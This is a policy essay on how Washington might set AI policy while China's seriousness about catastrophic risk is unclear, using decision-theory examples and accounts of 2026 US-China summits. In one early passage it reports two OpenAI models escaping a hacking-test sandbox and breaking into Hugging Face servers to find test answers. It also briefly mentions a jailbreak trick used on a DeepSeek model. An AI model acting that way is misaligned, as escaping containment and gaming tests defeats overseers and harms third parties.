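# US AI policy when China's seriousness about catastrophic risk is unknown

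## What is uncertain about China, and what must Washington decide?

The United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence in the world, and in September 2026 their governments agreed to hold talks on its risks and benefits. Washington must decide how much to rely on those talks and whether to slow or speed up its own AI work. Those decisions depend partly on whether China's leaders want to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe badly enough to make sacrifices for it, or raise the subject because it helps them gain an advantage. American officials, companies and researchers disagree about which is true.

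In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow AI development before it builds something that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The disagreement matters in practice because this argument depends on a claim about Chinese intentions, that China won't slow down. Thompson says many clever people in the industry defend that claim right after saying they are not experts on China.

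Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass harm from AI through misuse, accident or loss of human control. A small case of loss of control occurred in July 2026, when two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, were taking a test of hacking skill. The researchers had relaxed the models' safety restrictions but had given them no direct access to the internet. The models found a flaw that let them get out, inferred that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong Yan (2026) described the incident in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame for AI that may get out of control?"), published on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. The article compared the models to an exam candidate who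 climbs out of the hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

### Two readings, and the cases between them

China may sincerely want to reduce catastrophic risk and be willing to make real sacrifices to do so if others did too. Or it may be a rival that uses safety talks and agreements to gain advantage and would cheat when it expected to benefit.

A sincere risk-reducer and an instrumental rival would behave differently only when safety required a sacrifice. Suppose the United States and China promised not to train models above a certain size. A sincere risk-reducer would leave computing power idle, even where no inspector could see it. An instrumental rival would also sign, but would keep training larger models in an undeclared data center. Before then, the two might be impossible to tell apart, since both would send diplomats and publish warnings.

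Neither reading is a judgment on the Chinese government in general. China could sincerely want to reduce the risk and still compete hard for markets and buy restricted chips through middlemen. If it is instead using talk of risk to gain an advantage, it could still believe the danger is real and expect to handle it better than the United States would.

That last possibility overlaps with a third kind of China, one that fears the risk but will not slow down. It might put growth first, fear falling further behind, or expect somebody else to solve the problem. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. They leave the hard work on security and alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) to American companies and think they can use the results. A government with the same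 outlook would pay for safety research and welcome a hotline but refuse every limit on its own developers. American negotiators could therefore form opposite impressions of it, depending on the topic.

Another possibility is that China's agencies and companies disagree. In April 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a list of threats to the country in *Qiushi* that put the technology contest between great powers beside separatism, terrorism and espionage, according to the research firm Trivium China (2026). The commerce ministry has treated AI as one item in the trade talks. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, appears devoted to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that matches or beats human experts across fields. If these people want different things, China has no single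 intention. A promise from one ministry would be weak evidence of what a company will do next, and a breach could happen without any top leader having decided to cheat.

### The evidence for each reading

Some evidence from autumn 2026 supports the view that Beijing is sincere about catastrophic risk. On November 16, *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. In an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet, according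 to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

The article followed official Chinese statements on AI risk. In July President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that AI must always remain "under human control", and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *China's Mythos Moment*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, quotes the passage in English. In September China issued the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the group AI Safety Connect, praised it for addressing loss of control and malicious use, in an interview with Zhang Yong (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ("Miailhe: if AI had a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?").

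China's statements on AI safety are also backed by institutions and people. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, serves as the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other states. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, has recorded steep growth in the number of Chinese technical papers on frontier safety. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told a forum there in July that the risk of AI replacing humans and driving them extinct had always existed, a remark Guancha used as its headline, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

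The first support for the less hopeful readings is where the state puts its effort. China's biggest AI policy of recent years is "AI+", a plan to put AI into manufacturing, scientific research and much else, and the new Five-Year Plan extends it. Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees the technology as an enabler for a huge number of industries. In June, five months before Qing Yuan's warning, another Party journal, *Red Flag Manuscripts*, published Yang Jianlei's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more of?"). Yang described AI as a new tool of production and listed panic about machines replacing people among the confusions that could lead to strategic misjudgment if nobody cleared them up. Qiushi's July commentary, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) ("Let the thousand-mile horse of AI run both fast and steady"), argued that AI development needs both speed and stability,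 because speed alone is reckless and stability alone means stagnation.

Chinese laboratories talk openly about recursive self-improvement, the process that would drive an intelligence explosion. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), has called it a critical path to AGI while acknowledging new risks for human oversight. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea", as jacquesthibs noted. CNA reports in *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) that in September researchers from leading universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", which maps out five stages toward AI that improves itself without human intervention.

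### Why the evidence does not settle the matter

Evidence helps distinguish a sincere China from an instrumental rival only to the extent that it is more likely under one reading than the other. A sincere government would probably publish something like Qing Yuan's article. But a rival also has reasons to publish it, because it makes China look responsible, supports a Chinese claim to lead on global rules, and might encourage Americans who want to slow their own companies. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts at even odds and thinks a sincere China would publish such an article with probability 0.8 and a rival with probability 0.6. The observer's confidence in sincerity should then rise from 50 percent to about 57 percent (0.8 divided by 1.4). A finished data center left idle for safety reasons, with probabilities of perhaps 0.5 and 0.1, would raise it from 50 to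 83 percent. There is no public record of China making a sacrifice that large.

Each camp can also find support in the text of the article. The warning about survival takes up one sentence of a long piece. Elsewhere Qing Yuan asks governments to leave room for industrial experiment, attacks "individual countries" for their export controls, and proposes that cooperation begin with low-sensitivity subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, a list that does not include frontier models. Some readers take the article as the journal's own view and see no policy shift in it, and jacquesthibs points out that it contains no call to slow down. Zhong Yan's account of the OpenAI escape is similarly mixed. He treats loss of control as a danger that more and more people regard as real, rules out refusing to develop AI, and then uses the episode to fault the United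 States for its market-led approach and weak attention to safety.

Talk of self-improvement is also a poor test, because Chinese developers would probably talk about it however seriously China took catastrophic risk. They are following American developers, and Anthropic has itself described its Mythos model as edging closer to recursive self-improvement, as Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*. If such talk proved indifference to risk, it would prove that both countries are indifferent. The number of safety papers is a useful measure of what researchers find interesting and can get funded, but a weak test of seriousness, because a state can fund a lot of safety research without giving up a single training run.

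The vocabulary is also unclear. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) found no established definition of "loss of control" over AI in Chinese writing, where writers generally use the term to mean the absence of whatever they mean by control. An official who promises to keep AI under human control may be thinking of a runaway system, or of a public that the state can no longer control. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that China has rebuffed what it sees as American "fearmongering" and that the second fear, of people using AI to tear society apart, is more immediate for Beijing.

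China's seriousness about catastrophic risk may also be changing. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans debating AI have long treated each new development as a step toward AGI, while China's political leaders have considered each one without that conclusion in mind. Leaders who think this way could become more frightened within a few months, or less. The November article might then be an early sign of such a change, and a description of Chinese intentions that is correct in June could be wrong by December.

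### The summits of 2026

President Donald Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and planned a fourth meeting for December. The statements their governments made after the three meetings are the best public record of what each was willing to endorse.

The series began in Beijing in May. Commentators were talking of a cold war and an arms race in AI, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argued in the podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* that the word "race" was hard to justify because the United States and China had such different goals.

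The two sides then discussed AI in the eighth round of trade talks, held in the United States in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a commerce ministry spokesman called this their first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism. Officials had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024. In the talks just before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for a channel the two sides could use to contact each other about serious AI incidents.

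On September 22, days before the summit's results came out, Trump told the United Nations that American documents would start calling AI "super intelligence" and promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). The new name can mislead because Trump uses it for AI of every kind, while researchers use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far beyond human ability.

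The Washington summit produced a regular dialogue on AI and the incident channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, which contain no commitment to limit anything. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The State Council, China's cabinet, announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" for the same purpose, with the next exchange "in November 2026".

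The accounts differ on whether the two sides agreed to rename AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, they had agreed to call it "super intelligence". But the Chinese text still uses "AI" throughout, and *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (CNA, 2026) reported that the foreign ministry would say only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's term. The difference hardly matters in itself, but it shows that Washington can announce an agreement that Beijing has not put in writing. Berkowitz also noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

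The Chinese government's one-page statement gave little detail but added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that analysts called the steps incremental but worthwhile. Two days later, Beijing called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Beijing could have chosen those words because it wanted safety or because it wanted chips.

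On November 19, Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump cautioned that rules on AI might hold back new inventions, and Xi wanted humans to keep control of AI, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xi sounded more cautious than Trump in that day's speeches, but the next day Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Chinese analysts also find it hard to tell whether Washington is serious about risk.

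Bessent said in an interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes (Reuters, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he narrowed this to "major" military actions, and then to the launch of a "major military operation". The broadest version would cover a drone picking out a single target, while the narrowest might cover little more than starting a war. Without an agreed text, outsiders cannot tell which version Xi accepted.

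China's record of the Shenzhen meeting is short and adds little, so the claims about guardrails and military decisions rest on American accounts. The brevity is weak evidence of bad faith, because the September statement was also brief and still confirmed both the dialogue and the channel. But it leaves Beijing free to say later that it promised less.

No public report of a November session of the dialogue appears to have surfaced by December 5. The officials may have met without announcing it, or they may have postponed the session. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the fate of their tariff truce will compete with AI for attention.

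### What Washington has to choose

The American government has to act before it knows which China it faces, and it has several decisions in front of it at once.

One decision is how fast AI development should proceed at home. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed to "pace the frontier", with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, though the Straits Times columnist thought the phrase hollow. Bessent takes nearly the opposite view, that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Washington can require tests, delay some training runs, leave companies alone or push them to go faster, and it can adopt any of these policies regardless of what China does or make them depend on it.

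Washington must also decide how tightly to control chip exports. According to Bessent, Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip that Chinese buyers can get under license, and they have ordered few while they try to build their own. On November 16, the day *Qiushi* published its warning about human survival, the Commerce Department tightened access further, including to computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Beijing complains about such controls in the same articles in which it appeals for cooperation on safety, so decisions about chips also affect the climate for talks.

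Washington must decide which subjects the talks should cover first. Qing Yuan prefers low-sensitivity topics, which would build trust slowly and leave frontier models for later. Miailhe, in his interview with Zhang Yong, wanted to start with more sensitive topics, namely shared red lines on loss of control and malicious use, and practical work on detecting and responding to incidents. Washington must also decide whether to keep AI in the trade negotiations, where either side can exchange concessions on AI for concessions on soybeans and tariffs.

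The question is harder for agreements, because signing one can change what a country does. A country loses little if the other side ignores a hotline, but it would lose a great deal if it kept to a cap on training and the other side did not. Arrangements like the military understanding from Shenzhen fall between these two, and their meaning will be unclear until the two governments write them down.

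Finally, Washington can spend more on learning what Chinese laboratories do with their most capable models, who can order the laboratories to stop, and whether anyone has. China has been a "hard target" for American intelligence since 1949, according to Jonah Victor, a former senior China analyst at the Defense Department, and the title of his article, *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024), suggests that it is getting harder. But the questions about laboratories are narrower than the question of what Xi believes, and a satellite, a defector or a visiting engineer is more likely to help answer them.

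## What makes a policy robust to that uncertainty?

A robust policy gives acceptable results however seriously China takes catastrophic risk. Decision theorists have proposed several tests for what counts as acceptable, and these sometimes give different answers. A small example with invented numbers makes the tests easier to compare.

Suppose Washington has three options. It can race, building frontier AI as fast as possible with no agreement. It can sign an unverified pause deal, in which both countries promise to stop training larger models but neither can check on the other. Or it can hedge, holding back only while inspections show that China is holding back too, and keeping its chip export controls throughout. The table scores each policy out of 100 for how well it turns out for the United States, counting both safety and national power.

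| Policy (all scores invented) | Score if China is sincere | Score if China is a rival | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Unverified pause deal | 80 | 5 | 35 |
| Hedge | 70 | 35 | 10 |

The scores reflect the assumptions that a pause works very well if China keeps it and fails badly if China cheats, and that an American lead is worth a little more if China is a rival, because a rival would have exploited a lead of its own. The hedge loses some of the benefit of a simple pause, because inspections are slow and export controls cause resentment, but it limits the damage from cheating.

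### Four ways to choose

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Washington could choose a policy that dominated all the others without forming any view of China. No policy in the table dominates another, since racing is best against a rival, the pause is best with a sincere China, and the hedge comes second in both cases. Single measures sometimes pass this test, though. A no-regret measure is one whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks whatever China intends, so a strategy that includes it dominates the same strategy without it. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September could be such a measure, if it costs little and gives little away.

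Maximin means choosing the policy with the best worst case. The worst scores in the table are 30 for racing, 5 for the pause and 35 for the hedge, so a government following maximin would hedge. It would not need to estimate any probabilities, which helps when nobody can agree on them. The drawback is that evidence about how likely each case is doesn't affect the choice. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gives the example of a person who suspects that a ladder is defective. Replacing the ladder loses 1 unit. Using it gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it isn't. Under maximin the person replaces the ladder however many tests suggest that it is sound, because using it could still lead to an injury. Similarly, a finished Chinese data center left idle for safety reasons would not change a maximin choice as long as a rival China remained possible. *Modeling Uncertainty in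 Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods used in climate economics, finds that maximin is often too conservative.

A government could instead follow minimax regret, which means choosing the policy whose greatest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what a policy yields and what the best policy for the actual situation would have yielded. With a sincere China, the best available score is 80, so racing, at 30, has a regret of 50. Against a rival, the best score is 40, so the pause, at 5, has a regret of 35. The hedge has a regret of 10 with a sincere China and 5 against a rival, so it is the minimax regret choice by a wide margin.

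The rule goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage's article *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). In his later book he preferred the word "loss", partly because "regret" suggests that people eventually learn how much better they could have done. If Washington races China, it might never learn whether China would have kept a deal.

Savage defended the rule as a rule of thumb for people whose probabilities are too vague to use, not as a way to find the best policy. He found it most persuasive when the greatest possible loss was small compared with what the other serious options put at risk. The hedge in the table meets that condition. An official certain that China is sincere would think hedging wastes 10 points, and one certain that China is a rival would think it wastes 5. Both might accept the hedge while still disagreeing about China.

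The last test, expected value, does use probabilities. It weights each score by how likely that case is. If p is the chance that China is sincere, the three policies are worth:

- Race: 30p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 10p
- Unverified pause deal: 80p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 75p
- Hedge: 70p + 35(1 − p) = 35 + 35p

The hedge beats racing when 35 + 35p is greater than 40 − 10p, which happens when p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. It beats the pause when 35 + 35p is greater than 5 + 75p, which happens when p is below 3/4. An official who puts the chance of sincerity at 20 percent and a colleague who puts it at 70 percent should therefore both choose the hedge.

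These break-even values show how much a choice depends on beliefs about China. Without the hedge, racing and the pause break even at p = 7/17, or about 41 percent. Two officials who nearly agree about China, one putting p at 35 percent and the other at 45 percent, would then want opposite policies.

### When the hedge works less well

The hedge does so well because its assumed score against a rival is only 5 points below racing's. That assumption is generous. Inspectors might discover cheating late, American laboratories might need months to return to full speed, and China might have obtained the chips it needed through middlemen. Suppose these problems lower the hedge's score against a rival from 35 to 20 and leave everything else unchanged.

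The hedge is now worth 20 + 50p. It beats racing only when p is above 1/3 and the pause only when p is below 3/5. The official at 20 percent should now race, and the colleague at 70 percent should sign the pause deal, although neither has changed their mind about China. Maximin now leads to racing, whose worst score of 30 is higher than the hedge's 20. Minimax regret still leads to the hedge, because its greatest regret has risen only to 20, while the pause's remains 35 and racing's remains 50.

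If the hedge scores below 12 against a rival, it doesn't have the highest expected value at any value of p. A government following minimax regret would still choose it until the score fell to 5. The two tests agree when the hedge scores higher, but they disagree when it scores between 5 and 12.

A hedge between two extremes is robust only to the extent that it performs nearly as well against a rival as racing would. That depends on how quickly inspectors would notice a breach, how quickly American developers could respond, and how well the export controls hold. Engineers and intelligence analysts can study these factors without knowing what Xi Jinping believes.

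### Robust decision making

A government has to consider far more than two possible Chinas and three policies. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND Corporation study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), describes a method for larger problems called robust decision making. The method is designed for "deep uncertainty", in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely the possibilities are or how to value the results. American policy on Chinese AI meets all three conditions, since officials disagree about how dangerous the technology is, what Beijing wants and how much advantage they would give up for safety.

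In this method, people first propose strategies. A computer model then calculates each strategy's performance and regret in each of hundreds or even millions of plausible futures.

The analysts repeat the calculation with different values, since a general and a safety researcher would score the same outcome differently. They also have the computer search for futures in which a promising strategy does badly. People then redesign the strategy to cope with those futures, and the computer searches again. To test the hedge, the analysts might vary the delay before inspectors notice cheating, the size of the American lead and the number of smuggled chips. Lowering one score from 35 to 20 was a very small version of this search.

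Lempert and colleagues call a strategy robust if its regret is small across a wide range of futures and values, even if it is not the best in any of them. They borrow the idea of regret from Savage but do not strictly apply his minimax regret rule, because it can be too sensitive to improbable disasters. Decision-makers should know which futures their strategy handles badly and accept that choosing it means treating those futures as less important.

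The way analysts measure regret can also affect how policies rank. The RAND study uses relative regret as well, which divides the regret by the best score available in that future. In the original table, the hedge still comes first, with a relative regret of 12.5 percent in both cases. But racing and the pause change places, again without any change in anyone's view of China. In points, the greatest regret is 35 for the pause and 50 for racing. In relative terms, it is 87.5 percent for the pause and 62.5 percent for racing.

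Robust strategies are usually adaptive, meaning they specify in advance what to watch for and how to respond. In the study's test case, sustainable development over the 21st century, no fixed strategy was robust, and the researchers arrived at an adaptive one called "Safety Valve". The hedge is adaptive because American restraint continues or ends depending on what the inspectors find. Lempert and colleagues warn, though, that leaders can use adaptability as an excuse to delay hard choices. They also note that inflexibility sometimes wins concessions, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Beijing might concede less if it expects the American government to adjust.

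Robustness also suits some decision-makers better than others. People who want to preserve what they have should care about avoiding bad outcomes, but people who hope to overturn the existing order may care more about the few futures in which they could gain a lot. An American who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will gain a permanent advantage could therefore reject the hedge, even after agreeing with every score in the table.

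An analysis can combine regret with probabilities. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks climate policies by minimax regret, but only across rival models that experts cannot assign odds to. Within each model, it takes a probability-weighted average over the uncertain quantities. Analysts of AI policy could similarly estimate the chance that inspectors would find a hidden data center, and use regret to handle uncertainty about China's intentions.

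### Eight possible worlds

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, Foreign Affairs, January 27, 2026) applies similar reasoning to American strategy. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the government before studying law. They ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged" (powerful but uneven and limited for an extended period), whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or focusing on using and imitating what others build. With two possible answers to each of the three questions, they get eight possible worlds.

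| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What the United States might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Mobilize as for the Manhattan Project, tighten export controls, perhaps seek a fragile restraint agreement |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect its lead and slow down by itself if safety requires it |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively, build resilience, work with China to keep the technology from others |
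| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Consider holding back, while allowing for a secret Chinese effort |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Invest for a long contest and keep export controls |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead to concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad and rely less on export controls |
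| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Compete mainly over whose systems other countries use |

Sullivan and Feldman want officials to choose the world they think most likely and test every major policy against it. Officials should then look for ways to limit the damage in the most dangerous worlds, even unlikely ones. They should also ask which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do harm if their first guess was wrong. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the odds were changing.

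Few specific policies work well in all eight worlds. Strict export controls, for example, are essential in World 1 but could backfire in World 7, where China would quickly replicate American technology anyway. General strengths, including computing power, energy, skilled people, allies and the ability to manage risk, are useful in most worlds. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reach a similar list for a different uncertainty, which is when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. They recommend technical expertise in government, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways to track progress and forums for international coordination. Such lists are easy to agree on partly because they leave open whether anyone should slow down.

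The eight worlds also leave out whether China is sincere about reducing risk, which can't be inferred from whether it is racing. A sincere China could race because it saw the United States racing and had no agreement to rely on, while an instrumental rival could decline to race because copying was cheaper. Adding China's intentions as a fourth question would make sixteen worlds, and a restraint agreement in World 1 would be a very different proposition depending on whether China was sincere. Sullivan and Feldman expect the matrix to change in any case. If superintelligence turns out to be within reach, they would drop the four bounded worlds and ask instead whether superintelligence will be beneficial or dangerous.

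### Where these methods can mislead

An analysis needs more than two kinds of China, but adding others does not always weaken the case for the hedge. If China feared catastrophe and still refused to slow down, the conditional part of the hedge would never take effect, and Washington would have lost only the time it spent negotiating.

Adding a different case does overturn the result. Suppose there is a third case in which even a short lead in AI is decisive, and racing scores 60 while the hedge and the pause each score 5. The hedge's greatest regret rises to 55 while racing's stays at 50, so a government following minimax regret should race. This holds even if the new case is extremely unlikely, because the rule does not use probabilities. If China is otherwise equally likely to be sincere or a rival, racing has a higher expected value than the hedge only when the chance of the decisive-lead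 case is above about 24 percent. Supporters of racing who rely on that case should therefore give some argument about how likely it is.

The same weakness can favor caution. Sarma and colleagues discuss the common argument that governments should prepare for powerful AI soon because preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. They warn that, taken to extremes, this argument could justify almost any spending on precaution, since people can always point to some possible catastrophe.

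The example also treats China's intentions as fixed, but American conduct could change them, so the chance that China is sincere might differ under each policy. The hedge still has the higher expected value whenever that chance is above 1/7 under the hedge, regardless of how racing would affect China's intentions, because racing never scores more than 40.

A stranger defect of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice among the old ones. Suppose the options now include a joint US-Chinese laboratory for all frontier AI, which would score 110 with a sincere China, above the top of the old scale, and 0 with a rival. The hedge's regret with a sincere China rises from 10 to 40, because the best available score is now 110. The greatest regret is also 40 for the joint laboratory, 80 for racing and still 35 for the pause. Adding the laboratory would therefore make a government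 following the rule switch from the hedge to the unverified pause, even though it would not build the laboratory.

Savage took this objection from the statistician Herman Chernoff and compared the rule to a customer who switches his order from chicken to duck on learning that the butcher also has goose. He agreed that this would be absurd in a rule that claimed to find the best option, but replied that he had offered only a rule of thumb. In a government, whoever writes the list of options could use this defect to influence the result without arguing about any of them. Maximin and expected value do not have this problem because adding an option does not change the scores of the others.

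Finally, a compromise can have the smallest greatest regret of any option and still do worse, in every case, than the average result of choosing between the others at random. Suppose a loosely verified deal combined with half-enforced export controls scores 50 with a sincere China and 15 against a rival. If the only alternatives are racing and the unverified pause, the compromise's greatest regret is 30, smaller than either of theirs. But tossing a fair coin to choose between racing and the pause would average 55 with a sincere China and 22.5 against a rival, which is better in both cases. No government is likely to set its AI policy that way, but an official proposing a hedge should at least be able to show that it would do better than a coin toss.

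## Does the case for racing depend on China being indifferent to risk?

People who want the United States to race usually say that China won't slow down. That could be true even if China's government dreads an AI catastrophe, because it might expect the United States to keep building. The case for racing also requires claims about technology, military power and American self-control, and whether those are true doesn't depend on what China's leaders fear.

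### Four premises

The full argument has four premises:

1. The first country to build the most powerful AI will gain a decisive advantage over the others.
2. If the United States slows down, China will keep going.
3. The United States can win, keep its lead and use it to make AI safer.
4. Losing to China would be worse than the extra danger that racing creates.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential statement of the first premise in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons and wrote that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. President Trump's version is "WHOEVER WINS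 AI, WINS!" (reported in Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026). This premise is about what the technology can do, so it doesn't depend on China's attitude to risk.

The second premise does concern China's beliefs and choices. The Trump administration relied on it in September when, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, it flatly rejected the AI companies' calls to slow down, citing a fierce race with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge. Some Chinese evidence supports the premise too. China's foreign ministry objected to the companies' calls and warned against "fear-mongering". Chinese experts quoted by Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, saw the calls as another way to contain China. Beijing would therefore probably not follow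 a slowdown led by American companies. Its reaction is weaker evidence of how it would answer an offer that bound both countries equally.

The third premise depends partly on what China does, since it could steal American models or sabotage American data centers. But it depends at least as much on whether American leaders would ever give up some of their lead for safety.

The fourth premise compares the harm of losing to China with the harm of unsafe AI. Bessent thinks the harm of losing is enormous, and said in September that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Trump and his allies also consider the harm of unsafe AI small, dismissing the AI companies' safety worries as overblown or self-serving, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. How bad losing would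 be depends on what Beijing wants to do with its power. Chinese leaders could handle AI very carefully and still use it to dominate other countries.

### A break-even point

A simple calculation shows how the premises fit together. Suppose that racing leads to a catastrophe with chance r, and that a catastrophe would cost the United States D. If the United States holds back instead, China carries on with chance q. That would cost the United States L for falling behind. It would also bring a chance s that the Chinese project caused a catastrophe of its own, again costing D. If China held back as well, neither country would lose anything. The expected costs to the United States are:

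- Race: rD
- Hold back: q(L + sD)

Racing is better when it costs less, which happens when

q > rD / (L + sD)

With the invented values D = 100, L = 40, r = 0.1 and s = 0.1, the expected loss is 10 from racing and 50q from holding back. These are equal when q is 0.2, so Washington should race if it thinks China is more than 20 percent likely to carry on alone. If r is instead 0.4 and s is 0, the expected losses are 40 and 40q, which are equal only when q is 1. Even if China were certain to carry on, racing would be no better than holding back, so no belief about China would justify it.

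The table shows how the break-even value changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption (all values invented) | D | L | r | s | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 100 | 40 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Falling behind is as bad as a catastrophe | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| A catastrophe is 25 times as bad as falling behind | 1,000 | 40 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.71 |
| Racing is twice as dangerous as a lone Chinese project | 100 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
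| Racing and a lone Chinese project are both very dangerous | 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Racing is very dangerous and a lone Chinese project is safe | 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.00 |

If (r − s)D is at least as large as L, no belief about China can justify racing, because the danger that racing adds matches or outweighs the harm of falling behind. The fourth premise is that (r − s)D is smaller than L. In the last row it is not smaller, but only because a Chinese project is assumed to be perfectly safe. If a Chinese project would be as dangerous as the race, r equals s and the break-even value stays below 1 however large the risk is. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous could therefore still want to race if they were sure that China would carry on and would be just as dangerous alone.

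Katzke and Futerman give an example that fits the formula. In it, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. The United States considers Chinese domination and loss of control equally bad. The break-even value is then 10 percent, so a state that cared only about its own survival would race, despite the danger to humanity.

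Published estimates of the danger don't separate the two risks in the formula, which are the risk if countries race and the risk if only China continues. For example, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the overall chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at 10 percent at most, according to Pringle.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, which would raise s. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In American government tests, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. But these figures are mainly about misuse, and are little help in judging whether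 a Chinese laboratory would lose control of a much more powerful system. A Chinese project with no American competitor close behind could also move more slowly than either country would in a race.

### How much China's intentions matter

The chance q that China keeps racing differs from the chance that it is an instrumental rival, because a China sincerely worried about catastrophic risk might still race, and an instrumental rival might not.

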